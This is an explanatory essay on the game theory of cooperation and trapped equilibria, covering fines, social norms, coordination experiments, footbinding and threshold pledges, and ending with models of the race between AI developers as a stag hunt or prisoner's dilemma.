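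Taylor is right about the game as it stands. In a single prisoner's dilemma, each player also wants the other to cooperate, and this helps neither of them. But Hardin's point matters outside the model, where a firm that wants its rivals to test may collect evidence on them, complain publicly or help a struggling competitor comply. The model would have to include the burden of these efforts, and each firm might prefer to leave them to others.

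That temptation increases with the number of firms. Taylor thinks the most important effect of a larger group is to make conditional cooperation harder. With two firms, each knows if the other cheated and can withdraw its own restraint in response. If one of 30 firms cheats, the others may not know which one, and if they all stop testing, they also punish the 29 that complied.

### Fines and whom they fall on

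A fine on everyone who defects, like Hobbes's penalty described earlier, can deter cheating even if the firms never meet again. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a fine above 1 makes a firm test when its rival skips, because skipping is then worth less than the 0 it would get from testing. But the fine must be above 2 to make the firm test when its rival tests.

When the fine is between these amounts, each firm wants to do the opposite of what the other does, as in the hawk-dove game. For example, a fine of 1.5 reduces the payoff for exploiting a rival from 5 to 3.5, still more than 3, and reduces the payoff for mutual skipping to −0.5. One firm may then test while the other skips and pays the fine.

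A fine that falls only on those who cheat a cooperator has a different effect:

| Size of the fine | On every defector | Only on those who cheat a cooperator |
|---|---|---|
| **Below 1** | Prisoner's dilemma | Prisoner's dilemma |
| **Between 1 and 2** | Hawk-dove game | Prisoner's dilemma |
| **Above 2** | Restraint is dominant | Stag hunt |

Skyrms (2009), in *Evolution and the Social Contract*, makes the opposite change. He starts with a game in which cooperation is one of two equilibria and turns it into a prisoner's dilemma by making defection the better response to a cooperator. In his version the defector gets 4 instead of 3, so a fine above 1 for cheating a cooperator would make cooperation an equilibrium again.

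Like the sense of fairness described earlier, a fine only on firms that skip their tests while their rival tests still leaves each firm needing assurance that its rival will test. If the fine is *f*, a firm should test only if it thinks the probability that its rival will test is above 1/(*f* − 1). This threshold is one half for a fine of 3 and one quarter for a fine of 5. If the fine is barely above 2, the firm has to be almost certain. A larger fine can therefore make up for some lack of trust. A fine on every firm that skips its tests removes the need for assurance, but the authority then has to punish firms that skipped their tests only because their rivals did.

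These amounts assume that the authority catches every offender. If it catches one in four, the fine for each conviction must exceed 8 for the expected penalty to exceed 2. Fines of any size may fail to deter a firm that might be bankrupt by the time of the trial or that would become too powerful to punish.

### Norms that people follow on conditions

People sometimes cooperate when they will never meet again and nobody will fine them. In *The Rules We Live By*, the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri (2006) explains this by social norms. On her account, a rule is a social norm in a group if enough people know about it and prefer to follow it provided they believe that enough others follow it and that enough others expect them to follow it too. Some people also need to believe that the others might punish or reward them.

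A norm can exist without anyone being seen to follow it. Bicchieri cites an anthropologist's account of the Ik, a group of starving hunter-gatherers who had a norm of returning favours. They repaired their roofs at night so that nobody could offer help they would have to repay. Nobody broke the norm, but everyone tried to avoid situations in which it applied.

Bicchieri argues that when people meet the conditions for following a norm of cooperation, a prisoner's dilemma turns into a coordination game. The norm follower likes mutual cooperation best, then mutual defection, then exploiting a cooperator, and being exploited least. If both players have these preferences, each wants to match the other's choice. Cooperation then meets all the requirements that Lewis's definition of convention places on the players' preferences. Mutual defection is a suitable alternative, because even a defector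 prefers it to exploiting a cooperator. Bicchieri still distinguishes such norms from conventions, because the players started with a conflict of interest that became a coordination problem only because of the norm.

People who would be ashamed to exploit a stranger may well have these preferences, but not all rivals will. A firm that has decided to skip its tests would probably be glad to learn that its competitor was still testing, even if it disliked being the first to cheat. It would then be in a competitive stag hunt, as with the fine on those who cheat a cooperator.

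According to Bicchieri, people may follow a norm because they fear punishment, because they want to please others, or because they accept that others are entitled to expect it of them. The first two motives are weak when nobody is watching, but the third can work even in secret, where retaliation fails. It is still conditional, because a norm follower who sees someone defect may conclude that fewer people share the norm than she thought, and may start defecting herself. Even a conscientious firm may therefore need evidence that its rivals are complying.

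### Does obligation do any work of its own?

Under the theory of repeated games, restraint may be stable without duty. Binmore defines a social contract as the common understandings that let people coordinate on one of the many equilibria of the "game of life". He argues that only an equilibrium can last, because police officers and judges, like the officers of Hobbes's sovereign, are players in the game too. If their duties conflict with their incentives for long enough, their institutions will decay. Cooperation among strangers in a single prisoner's dilemma is a social contract under Lewis's definition, but Binmore would say that it is not a workable one.

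Widerquist (2009), in *Review of Ken Binmore, Natural Justice*, observes that Binmore equates justice with a working social contract. Binmore quotes Gauthier's objection, "Were duty no more than interest, morals would be superfluous," and replies that there were no moral certainties before there were societies, and that moral codes are the conventions that allow a society to function.

Binmore's thesis is that only equilibria last, and he lets the payoffs cover any goals that people pursue consistently. If these include doing one's duty, which Lewis also counted among people's preferences, the thesis is unsurprising. If the payoffs leave duty out, it is much more interesting but might be false.

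In *Why do people cooperate?*, Binmore (2006) defends Hobbes's view that rational cooperation does not require people to be nice. He accepts that most people will often make small sacrifices for others and that a few will sometimes make big ones. Even a small sacrifice can sustain restraint when self-interest almost does. If *d* is 0.45 and cheating is discovered after one round, a firm gets about 5.8 by cheating and 5.5 by testing, so a reluctance to cheat worth 0.4 would keep it honest. If cheating would eliminate its rival for good, the firm would gain about 3.6 by cheating, and its reluctance would have to be much stronger.

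Another reply is that whether an arrangement can last is a different question from whether anyone ought to comply with it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the basic idea of a social contract is that people's agreement shows their arrangements to be legitimate, just or binding. Stability alone doesn't show this. A shopkeeper who pays a gangster for protection may be in an equilibrium with him but owes him nothing. Fair play, Gauthier's constrained maximization and Gilbert's joint commitments are all attempts to explain why people should comply.

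As Seabright (2006) explains, Binmore thinks moral rules settle conflicts over who gets what by selecting between equilibria. This is a substantial role, since the folk theorem allows so many equilibria. But people who choose an arrangement because it is fair may also stay with it for that reason when their interests change.

Green (2006), in *Lewis, Mill, and Milquetoast*, notes that the treaty of toleration is a version of what Rawls calls a "mere modus vivendi", and that Rawls considers this inadequate. Rawls worried that such a peace depends on the balance of power. If the Inquisitor's chance of victory rises from 50% to 70%, he no longer has a reason to keep the peace.

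Lewis's partial answer is that when a treaty has lasted long enough, people may become tolerant by habit, even proudly and cheerfully, and stop asking how a war would turn out. This habit could preserve the peace through a temporary change in the odds. But an Inquisitor who calculated the odds during that time would find that he preferred war. If he also believed that he owed the heretics toleration in return for theirs, he would still have a reason not to start one.

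## Why groups stay in patterns that nobody wants

The expectations that keep restraint stable can also stop a group from adopting it. A group is in a trapped equilibrium if its present pattern is stable even though everyone would prefer a different one. Mutual racing in the competitive stag hunt and mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma are both examples. But people stay in these two patterns for different reasons, so a remedy that works in one game may do nothing in the other.

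### Hockey helmets

In 1969, Teddy Green of the Boston Bruins suffered a severe head injury from a hockey stick, and *Newsweek* reported on why professional players did not wear helmets. Schelling (1973) begins *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* with the magazine's answers. The Chicago star Bobby Hull blamed vanity. Many players believed a helmet would put them at a disadvantage, and others feared ridicule. Ormerod repeats one player's explanation: "I don't because the other guys don't". Yet according to a column in the *Taipei Times* (2005), players who vote in secret almost always favour a rule requiring helmets.

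In a small model, these reasons can create three different traps. Suppose the protection of a helmet is worth 3 to a player. If everyone wears one, each player gets 3, and if nobody does, each gets 0. A player who goes without a helmet when his opponents wear them gets only his competitive edge. A player who wears one when his opponents don't gets the protection, but he loses the same edge to them and may also face ridicule.

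| What holds the players in | Edge | Ridicule | Only player without a helmet | Only player with a helmet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Temptation** | 4 | 0 | 4 | −1 |
| **Lack of assurance** | 2 | 2 | 2 | −1 |
| **Mistaken beliefs** | 2 | 0, but players expect 2 | 2 | 1, but players expect −1 |

When the edge is worth 4, the players are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each would take his helmet off even if all the others kept theirs on, so universal helmet-wearing is not an equilibrium. When the edge and the ridicule are each worth 2, it is an equilibrium, because a player who took his helmet off would drop from 3 to 2. But nobody wants to be the first to put a helmet on. In the last case, each player privately favours helmets but thinks that few others do. He expects ridicule that he would not get, and he would put on a helmet if he knew what the others thought.

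The secret ballots do not show which trap the players were in, because the players all prefer 3 to 0 in every row. A compulsory rule would also help in every row. The National Hockey League introduced one in 1979 but exempted players who already had professional contracts, and the last player without a helmet retired in 1997. Vanity, habit or the competitive edge presumably outweighed the protection for the few who still played without helmets against opponents who wore them.

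Convention explains why people stay in a pattern nobody wants when they lack assurance that others would change too. Going bareheaded is then a broad convention, because each player would lose by changing alone but would wear a helmet if he expected the others to. If each player is instead tempted to go bareheaded whatever the others do, his expectations make no difference, so convention doesn't explain the pattern. If the players are mistaken about each other's attitudes, their expectations do matter, but the pattern fails the common knowledge requirement in both Lewis's and Vanderschraaf's definitions of convention.

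A pattern can be a convention whether or not anyone minds it. If everyone prefers an alternative, that alternative would be a social contract once they reached it, and the present pattern would be its state of nature. Their shared preference gives each of them a reason to support a joint move, but not to move alone.

### How much confidence is enough

Let *R* be a firm's payoff when it and its rival both hold back, and *P* its payoff when both race. Let *T* be what it gets by racing while the rival holds back, and *S* what it gets by holding back while the rival races. If the rival holds back with probability *p*, holding back is worth *pR* + (1 − *p*)*S* on average and racing is worth *pT* + (1 − *p*)*P*. Holding back is better when *p*(*R* − *T*) is greater than (1 − *p*)(*P* − *S*), which gives the condition:

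*p* > (*P* − *S*) / [(*R* − *T*) + (*P* − *S*)]

In the competitive stag hunt, *R*, *T*, *P* and *S* are 4, 3, 2 and 0, so the formula gives 2/(1 + 2), the same two thirds as before. The formula assumes that *P* is greater than *S* and *R* is greater than *T*, so it does not apply to a prisoner's dilemma.

The formula does not include the difference between *R* and *P*, which measures how much the firm prefers mutual restraint to mutual racing. If *R* and *T* were 104 and 103 instead of 4 and 3, both firms would want mutual restraint far more, but each would still need to be more than two-thirds confident that the other would show restraint. Stronger warnings about the dangers of racing may therefore change nothing unless they also change what a firm gains or loses by acting differently from its rival.

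The game theorists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten named two ways an equilibrium can be more attractive than another. An equilibrium is payoff dominant if everyone does better in it than in any other equilibrium. In a symmetric game with two players and two options, an equilibrium is risk dominant if its option is the better choice for someone who thinks the other player is equally likely to choose either. Restraint is therefore risk dominant when a player needs less than 50% confidence that the other will hold back to do the same. In the competitive stag hunt, holding back is worth 2 at even odds and racing is worth 2.5, so racing is risk dominant although restraint is payoff dominant. Repetition can reverse this. In the earlier example of "contract by convention", a firm needed only a one-in-seven chance that its rival would test conditionally to make doing the same worthwhile, so conditional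 testing was both payoff dominant and risk dominant.

Harsanyi and Selten at first held that rational players would choose the payoff-dominant equilibrium, but Harsanyi later gave priority to risk dominance. Some results about large populations support the change. Suppose many firms meet in random pairs, and each usually makes the best reply to what the others have been doing but occasionally makes a mistake. If all of them are holding back, racing becomes the best reply once more than a third make mistakes at about the same time, whereas a switch from racing to restraint takes mistakes by more than two thirds. Both events are rare, but the second is so much rarer that the population spends most of its time racing. Michihiro Kandori, George Mailath and Rafael Rob proved a general result of this kind in 1993, as did H. Peyton Young. These results depend on how firms adjust, and if firms imitate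 whoever is doing best instead of working out a best reply, the population may mostly hold back.

Each additional rival makes it harder for a firm to be confident that all the others will hold back. Suppose a firm that holds back gets a payoff of 4 only if every rival does too, and one racer does as much damage as several. Holding back is then worthwhile only if the probability that all the rivals hold back is above two thirds. With four rivals who decide independently, each must hold back with a probability above (2/3)^(1/4), or about 90%.

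| Number of rivals | How reliable each must be |
|---|---|
| 1 | 67% |
| 2 | 82% |
| 4 | 90% |
| 9 | 96% |

If four rivals are each 80% likely to hold back, and they decide independently, the chance that all four hold back is only about 41%, so the firm should race even though it expects each one to hold back. If all four respond to the same news and always act alike, each needs to be only two-thirds likely to hold back for the firm to do the same.

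### Coordination failure in the laboratory

*Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1990) tested whether people who all prefer the same equilibrium will reach it. Students in groups of 14 to 16 each chose an effort from 1 to 7. Each received 60 cents, plus 20 cents times the lowest effort in the group, minus 10 cents times their own effort. Each student therefore got $1.30 if all chose 7 and 70 cents if all chose 1, but a student who chose 7 when somebody else chose 1 got 10 cents. The students could not communicate, and after each round they normally learned only the group's lowest effort.

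Any level of effort is an equilibrium if all the players choose it, and everyone does best when that level is 7. But *An "Evolutionary" Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil's Experimental Results* (Crawford, 1991) reports that 72% of the students were choosing 1 by the tenth round. The students understood the game, since 84% chose 7 in the first round after the experimenters made effort free, and 96% did so by the fifth. When effort became costly again, 84% were back at 1 within five rounds.

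Under the formula, a student deciding between 7 and 1, who expects the others to choose one or the other, stands to gain or lose 60 cents by choosing 7. He should choose it only if he thinks it more likely than not that all the others will. In a group of 15, this means each of the other 14 must be about 95% likely to choose 7.

In a pair, the partner has to be only 50% reliable. When the same two students played together in every round, 90% of them reached the highest effort within seven rounds. But students who changed partners each round showed no clear trend, so a small group was not enough to produce high effort. Having a fixed partner probably also helped, because a student could choose a high effort in one round to encourage the partner to choose a higher one in the next.

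In related experiments that Crawford describes, pay depended on the group's median effort instead of the lowest, so one cautious member could not lower everyone's pay. Nearly all of those groups settled at the median effort of their first round. But Al-Ubaydli warns against always attributing a repeated bad outcome to the group's history. People may make the safe choice in every round because they are averse to risk, whatever happened in the first.

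In *A Change Would Do You Good* (2004, final version 2006), Brandts and Cooper studied how groups can escape such patterns. Students in Barcelona and Cleveland formed 58 "firms" of four and played for 30 rounds. In each round, every "employee" chose to work hard for 0, 10, 20, 30 or 40 hours. Each received 200 points, minus 5 for every hour they worked, plus a bonus for every hour worked by whoever in the firm worked least. For the first ten rounds the bonus was 6, so an extra hour gained an employee 1 point if everyone else matched it and lost them 5 if anyone didn't. By the tenth round, 45 firms had at least one employee working zero hours.

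The experimenters then raised the bonus in most of the firms. An employee who goes from 0 to 10 hours loses 50 points unless all three colleagues follow. The table shows how confident he must be to break even.

| Bonus | Chance that all three colleagues follow | How reliable each must be |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 5/6 | 94% |
| 8 | 5/8 | 85% |
| 10 | 1/2 | 79% |
| 14 | 5/14 | 71% |

Brandts and Cooper give 5/11 and 76% for the highest bonus, but their payoffs imply the lower figures in the table.

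Raising the bonus after the tenth round helped. Of the 48 firms that received an increase, 33 had a higher minimum by the twentieth round. Of the 38 that had started from a minimum of zero, 15 had all four employees working the full 40 hours, and 11 were still at zero. In firms whose bonus stayed at 6, pausing and restarting the game had no lasting effect.

Larger increases in the bonus did not work better, although the formula suggests they should. Of the firms starting from zero, 8 out of 14 reached full effort with a bonus of 8 or 10, but only 7 out of 24 did with a bonus of 14. Brandts and Cooper conclude that the increase worked mainly as a signal to employees to raise their effort together. Success usually required more than one employee to respond with a large jump in effort, and firms tended to do better when more employees did so. When the bonus later returned to 6 in some firms,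 their minimum effort fell, but not to its original level.

That persistence may be fragile. In a similar experiment, Hamman, Rick and Weber gave groups at the bad equilibrium temporary rewards or penalties. Coordination improved while these lasted, but most of the benefit disappeared afterwards. Talking may be a better remedy. In *It's What You Say Not What You Pay*, Brandts and Cooper (2005) let managers send messages as well as change the bonus, and found that communication was more effective.

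### Enforcing a norm that one dislikes

The psychologists Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller found in 1993 that most students were less comfortable with heavy drinking than they believed other students to be. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance. It ought to be fragile, as it is in Hans Christian Andersen's story, where a child says that the emperor is naked and the adults discover that they had all been pretending.

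Willer, Kuwabara and Macy (2009), in *The False Enforcement of Unpopular Norms*, asked why patterns that nobody wants often persist even after someone speaks out against them. They suspected that people who conform only under pressure also criticise anyone who does not, so as to look sincere. In their first experiment, 52 students tasted three cups of non-alcoholic wine. The first two cups were identical, and the third contained vinegar. Before rating the wines, each student read the ratings of four supposed fellow tasters, who all praised the first cup and ranked the second even below the one with vinegar. After the student had rated the wines, a fifth supposed taster rated the first two cups equally. A computer had generated all five tasters' ratings.

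Of the 51 students whose data survived, 27 rated the second cup below the first. All the students then graded the other tasters' ability, half of them publicly and half anonymously. The students who had conformed graded the dissenter higher than the majority when grading anonymously, but lower when grading publicly.

A second experiment with 76 students replaced the wine with a deliberately unintelligible essay, which the researchers attributed to a Harvard professor. On a scale from 0 to 4, students rated it 1.56 on average in private and 2.73 after reading four favourable opinions. As in the wine experiment, those who had conformed marked the dissenter down in public. In private, they graded the dissenter and the majority about equally.

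In a third experiment, 45 students guessed how highly someone who had praised the essay in public rated it in private. They guessed higher if that person had also criticised a dissenter (7.7 compared with 6.3 out of 10). False enforcement can therefore convince others that a norm has more support than it does, which increases the pressure on them to conform.

The samples were small, and the researchers inferred private beliefs instead of asking about them. Some of the 27 conformists may have preferred the first cup, since 11 students preferred the second although both held the same wine. False enforcement also seems to need some uncertainty, since students in a pilot of 18 did not go along when the supposed tasters praised the wine with vinegar. The students also lost nothing by criticising the dissenter. In *Faking It Is Hard to Do*, Kim and Zuckerman Sivan question how easily enforcers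 can fool an audience, since someone who goes out of his way to enforce a norm may arouse suspicion.

People may also keep acting the same way after their preferences change. *Social conformity under evolving private preferences* (Duffy and Lafky, 2021) studies groups in which a minority opinion gradually became the majority opinion. People who held the new majority opinion could still hide it and conform to the old one.

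### Can a committed minority tip the rest?

In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) recruited 194 people online and divided them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, members met in random pairs and tried to give the same name to a picture of a face. They earned money if the names matched and lost money if they didn't. Every group soon agreed on a name. The researchers then added confederates who always used a different one.

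In the five groups where confederates made up less than a quarter of the members, only 6% of the others were using the new name by the end. In the five where confederates made up 25% to 31%, at least 72% of the others adopted it. In one pair of groups, a single additional confederate was enough to change the outcome.

A person should switch only if more than half of his partners will use the new name. A quarter can still be enough because people judge by a limited number of recent meetings. Participants in this experiment behaved roughly as if they remembered the last 12. If 25% of partners use the new name, the chance of meeting it in more than half of 12 encounters is about 1 in 70. If only 15% do, the chance is about 1 in 1,500. Each person who switches makes the new name more common, which makes others more likely to switch.

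Centola and colleagues do not expect 25% to be the tipping point everywhere. People in their groups had no reason to prefer the old name except that others used it. A minority that wants to replace racing with restraint has a harder task, because in the competitive stag hunt people need to expect restraint from more than two thirds of those they meet. If 25% held back, someone who remembered 12 meetings would see restraint in more than two thirds of them only about once in 2,500 times. Members of the minority would also get 0 whenever they met a racer, instead of the 2 they would get by racing. In a prisoner's dilemma, even a very large minority might only convince the others that there were more people to exploit.

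### How footbinding ended

For centuries, many Chinese families bound their young daughters' feet so tightly that the bones broke and the girls could never walk normally again. In *Ending Footbinding and Infibulation* (1996), the political scientist Gerry Mackie argues that this was a convention of the marriage market. Parents expected their daughter's future husband to want bound feet, so a family that refused would harm her chances of marrying well. Even parents who hated the practice had a reason to continue it as long as other families did. Like the hockey players, they lacked assurance that others would change too, but much more was at stake.

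Missionaries and Chinese reformers began to campaign against footbinding in the late nineteenth century. They explained the harm it did and pointed out that women elsewhere did not bind their feet. They also founded associations whose members pledged not to bind their daughters' feet and not to let their sons marry women with bound feet. The pledge about sons gave the daughters of other members someone to marry. Joining therefore made sense once an association had enough families to provide a reasonable choice of husbands and wives, even if most of the country had not been persuaded.

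Mackie regards the speed of the change as evidence for this account. In one rural district south of Beijing, the share of girls with bound feet fell from 99% in 1889 to 94% in 1899, and to zero by 1919. A convention that had passed a tipping point would collapse in roughly this way. But governments were also banning foot-binding in these years, and factories were replacing handmade cloth.

In *Bound Feet, Young Hands* (2017), the anthropologists Laurel Bossen and Hill Gates draw on interviews with about 1,800 elderly women to argue that families bound girls' feet mainly to make them sit still and spin, weave or do other handwork that the family could sell. When factories made this work worthless, families stopped binding. On this view, many parents benefited from their daughters' labour and were not trapped in a practice they disliked.

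Bossen and Gates also worked with the anthropologist Melissa Brown and colleagues on a 2012 study of several thousand rural women. In most of the regions they studied, women with bound feet were not significantly more likely than others to marry into a wealthier household. This counts against the idea that binding improved a woman's marriage prospects, though perhaps less than it first appears, because Mackie would also expect women with natural feet to marry well where footbinding was already in decline.

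Mackie applied the same theory to infibulation, a severe form of female genital cutting, and hoped that pledges could end it too. If cutting were a convention that families had to share, we would expect nearly all or nearly none of the families in a community to practise it. Charles Efferson and colleagues reported in 2015 that many communities in Sudan were in between, with families that cut their daughters living alongside families that did not. Pledges may still help there, but a theory in which everyone must change together does not describe those communities well.

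### Pledges that take effect at a threshold

Lewis did not pay the $10 that the millionaire asked for, because he would have lost it if any of the other 999 men failed to pay. A promise of refunds would have removed that risk. A conditional pledge offers the same protection, because each person agrees to act only if a certain number of others sign.

Suppose five firms are racing, with the payoffs of the competitive stag hunt, and one racer is enough to spoil restraint for the rest. They consider a pledge to hold back that takes effect only if all five sign. If any firm refuses, they all keep racing and still get 2. If all sign and comply, each gets 4. A firm that expects signatories to keep their word therefore risks nothing by signing. Once the pledge is in force, no firm gains by breaking it alone, so it needs no penalty for violations.

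In a prisoner's dilemma, signing a pledge is just as easy, but complying is harder, and both firms might sign and then break their word. They would need a penalty or the prospect of future retaliation in addition to the pledge. In a deadlock, the party that prefers general defection has no reason to sign.

The threshold also has to suit the problem. Heal and Kunreuther show that when people's choices reinforce each other, a group can be tipped from a worse equilibrium into one that is better for everyone. A few hundred families could benefit from giving up foot-binding and marrying among themselves, even while the rest of China continued the practice. If four firms held back while a fifth raced, the four would get 0, so a threshold of four would leave them worse off than before. But a threshold of five gives every firm a veto, including one that privately hopes to win the race.

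If a pattern persists because people mistakenly believe that few others agree with them, a pledge can help by showing how many do. This works poorly if the names are public from the start, because those who fear ridicule will wait, and a short list of signatures will strengthen their belief that they are alone. An organiser can avoid this by keeping the names secret until enough people have signed. Even those who enforce the norm in public could then sign, just as the wine tasters gave the dissenter better grades in private.

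A secret list does not help a firm judge whether its rivals are sincere, because a rival that most wants to race alone also has a reason to sign. Its signature may persuade the others to hold back. Firms that suspect this again need assurance that the others will comply. If a single breach would defeat the agreement, each of the five firms should comply only if it thinks the other four are each about 90% likely to keep their word.

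## The race between AI developers as a game

People who want their own side to race for powerful AI often argue that restraint is pointless, because a rival would build it anyway and that would be worse. This argument treats the race as a prisoner's dilemma. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, which a philosophy teacher posted on the forum LessWrong in 2026, uses a small model to argue that the race may be a stag hunt instead. Results from other models differ, mostly because they rest on different assumptions about how much a developer loses, and how much danger it avoids, by holding back.

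### Winning, losing and losing control

Suppose two developers could each build a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human. If neither builds one, both get 0. If one wins the race and keeps control of its system, it gets *W* and the loser gets −*W*. But the winner loses control with probability *p*, in which case both get −*D*.

A developer that races alone is sure to finish first, so on average it gets (1 − *p*)*W* − *pD*. Its rival, which held back, gets −(1 − *p*)*W* − *pD*. If both race, each is equally likely to win, so the gains and losses of *W* cancel out and each gets −*pD*.

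Against a rival that is racing, racing is always better than holding back, by (1 − *p*)*W*. The type of game therefore depends on whether a developer would also race against a rival that held back. It would if (1 − *p*)*W* is greater than *pD*, which gives the condition:

*p* < *W*/(*W* + *D*)

If *W* is 10 and *D* is 90, the dividing line is 10%. The table shows one developer's payoffs on either side of it.

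| | *p* = 5% | *p* = 20% |
|---|---|---|
| **Both hold back** | 0 | 0 |
| **It races alone** | 5 | −10 |
| **Both race** | −4.5 | −18 |
| **It holds back alone** | −14 | −26 |

At a 5% risk, this is a prisoner's dilemma. At 20%, the payoffs have the same order as in the competitive stag hunt, so neither developer wants to be the first to race. In both cases, both developers prefer mutual restraint to a general race, so mutual restraint would be a social contract at any level of risk. But it is self-enforcing only when the risk is above 10%, and at those levels a general race is also stable, as a broad convention.

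*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* responds to commentators including Hunter Ash, who claimed that deterrence fails unless the chance of catastrophe is well above 50%. In this model, that would be true only if a catastrophe were no worse than victory is good. If a catastrophe is 9 times as bad as victory is good, the threshold is 10%, and if it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1%.

### How much assurance the developers need

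Above the dividing line, a developer still has to decide whether to trust its rival. By the formula in the previous section, it should hold back only if its confidence in the rival's restraint is above:

(1 − *p*)*W*/(*pD*)

With the same payoffs, this is 81% when *p* is 12% and 44% when *p* is 20%. When *p* passes about 18%, restraint becomes risk dominant, meaning that even odds are enough. When the risk is just above the dividing line, an agreement is possible but very fragile.

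Ash worried mainly about how terrible it would be to lose. According to the post, this doesn't affect the dividing line between a stag hunt and a prisoner's dilemma, which is correct because a developer racing alone can't lose. But it does affect how confident a developer must be that its rival will show restraint. If the loss is 30 instead of 10, a developer facing a 20% risk needs 62% confidence instead of 44%. Fear of losing can therefore keep both sides racing even in a stag hunt.

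In 2019, Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield listed five factors that make AI developers more likely to cooperate. The first is trust that the others will cooperate. The other four concern the payoffs: more to gain from cooperating together, less to lose by cooperating alone, less to gain by exploiting a cooperator, and more to lose if nobody cooperates. In a stag hunt, each of these four reduces the trust a developer needs in order to cooperate. But they can't all be adjusted separately. If the potential catastrophe is worse, exploiting a cooperator is less attractive, but the outcome is also worse for a developer that holds back alone.

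The model's practical conclusion depends on the ratio of *D* to *W*. The post calls a ratio of 9 conservative, because a catastrophe would probably mean extinction, and notes that Dario Amodei and Elon Musk, who lead two of the competing companies, have put the probability of catastrophe at 10% or more. A commenter replies that an individual leader might expect superintelligence to save him from ageing and death. This objection is serious because the payoffs that matter are those of the people who decide. For a leader who thought victory as good as catastrophe was bad, the threshold probability of catastrophe would be 50%.

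The assumption that the winner gains exactly what the loser loses also matters when the risk is low. Suppose winning is worth 10 but losing is worth −2. A general race is worth 4(1 − *p*) − 90*p* to each developer, which is positive when *p* is below about 4%. Below that level, both developers prefer a general race to mutual restraint, so the game is a deadlock and mutual restraint is not even a social contract.

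### When one developer is ahead or less worried

Now suppose one developer, the leader, has an 80% chance of winning if both race. With the original payoffs and a 5% risk, a race between them is worth 0.95 × (8 − 2) − 4.5 = 1.2 to the leader and −10.2 to its rival. The leader prefers this race to mutual restraint as long as the risk is below 6.25%.

This problem disappears before restraint becomes self-enforcing. In this model, racing against a rival is never better than racing alone, so a developer that would not race alone also prefers mutual restraint to a general race. But the leader still needs more assurance than its rival, because it gives up a likely victory if it holds back while the rival races, whereas the rival would probably have lost anyway. At a 20% risk, the leader should hold back only if it is at least 56% confident that the rival will too, while the rival needs to be only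 24% confident.

Disagreement about the risk can be worse than unequal strength. Suppose one developer puts *p* at 5% and the other at 20%. The optimist will race whatever its rival does, because it expects 5 from racing alone. The pessimist knows this and expects −18 if it races and −26 if it holds back, so it races too. Both would prefer mutual restraint, but it is not an equilibrium. To change this, the pessimist would have to persuade the optimist that the risk is higher, since becoming more worried itself would not help.

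With more developers, restraint can last only if even the most optimistic one puts the risk above the dividing line. If each of ten developers independently has a 90% chance of doing so, the chance that all ten do is only about 35%.

A lead has a different effect in the model that Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published in 2016. Much of the later work builds on this model. Each team chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1, and more safety slows it down. The winner causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e* and a disaster at 0, so *e* measures the enmity between the teams.

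Suppose both teams know that the leader is ahead by an amount *g*, which is less than *e*. The other team can overtake it only by choosing a safety level below *s* − *g*, so overtaking is worth at most *s* − *g*. Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). So the leader can choose a safety level as high as *g*/*e* without giving its rival a reason to overtake. If its lead is 0.3 and *e* is 1, it chooses 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70%. If *e* is 0.5, it chooses 0.6 and the chance falls to 40%. Armstrong and his colleagues also found that teams that know each other's capabilities can be in more danger than teams that don't, because a close race tempts both to lower their safety levels.

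### Does a worse catastrophe deter anyone?

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that each choose between a baseline programme and an accelerated one. Exactly one of them will build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could replace people in most or all economically and militarily important intellectual work. The country that builds it gets *A* and the other gets *B*. If only one country accelerates, the other's chance of building AGI falls from one half to *x*. If either accelerates, both countries' payoffs fall by *c*, which represents the added danger.

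Accelerating against a cautious rival is therefore worth (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) − *c*. If this is positive, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If it is negative, both going slowly and both accelerating are equilibria. Suppose *A* is 10, *B* is 2 and *x* is one quarter, so that the better chance of being first is worth 2:

| | *c* = 1 | *c* = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| **Both choose baseline** | 6 | 6 |
| **It accelerates alone** | 7 | 5 |
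| **Both accelerate** | 5 | 3 |
| **It stays at baseline alone** | 3 | 1 |

Despite the report's title, its model is a prisoner's dilemma only when the danger is small compared with the advantage of being first. This is close to the result on LessWrong, although restraint is milder here, since a cautious country goes more slowly and may still win.

Abraham and colleagues also let the countries earn something in each round before AGI arrives. If each country keeps to one programme throughout, restraint is easier to sustain when the cautious programme earns more in the meantime. For companies, accelerating seems more likely to earn more, since a faster developer usually has better products to sell. Suppose *c* is 3 and a country that accelerates alone earns an extra 0.5 per round. By the report's formula, restraint is then self-enforcing only if the chance that AGI arrives in any given round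 is above one third, because at lower chances the immediate profits outweigh the danger.

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that even the threat of an enormous shared catastrophe will not stop a race already under way. A developer that waits still suffers if its rival's system escapes control, so the harm counts equally against waiting and deploying, and cancels out. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the conditions under which developers deploy a system despite expecting a loss, and finds that this region widens as the catastrophe gets worse.

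The same cancellation occurs in the LessWrong model. Against a racing rival, a developer gets −*pD* by racing and −(1 − *p*)*W* − *pD* by holding back, so the difference doesn't include *D*. But *D* does not cancel when the rival is holding back, because mutual restraint avoids the catastrophe. The prospect of a worse catastrophe can therefore keep an existing halt in place, but it doesn't give anyone a reason to stop first. Tan draws a similar contrast with Abraham and colleagues, who model the choice before the race begins.

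Tan proposes making developers liable for unsafe systems and making the winner share the prize. In the LessWrong model, halving what the winner takes from the loser lowers *W* from 10 to 5 and the dividing line from 10% to about 5%. It also reduces what a developer loses by being the only one to hold back, which a larger *D* does not.

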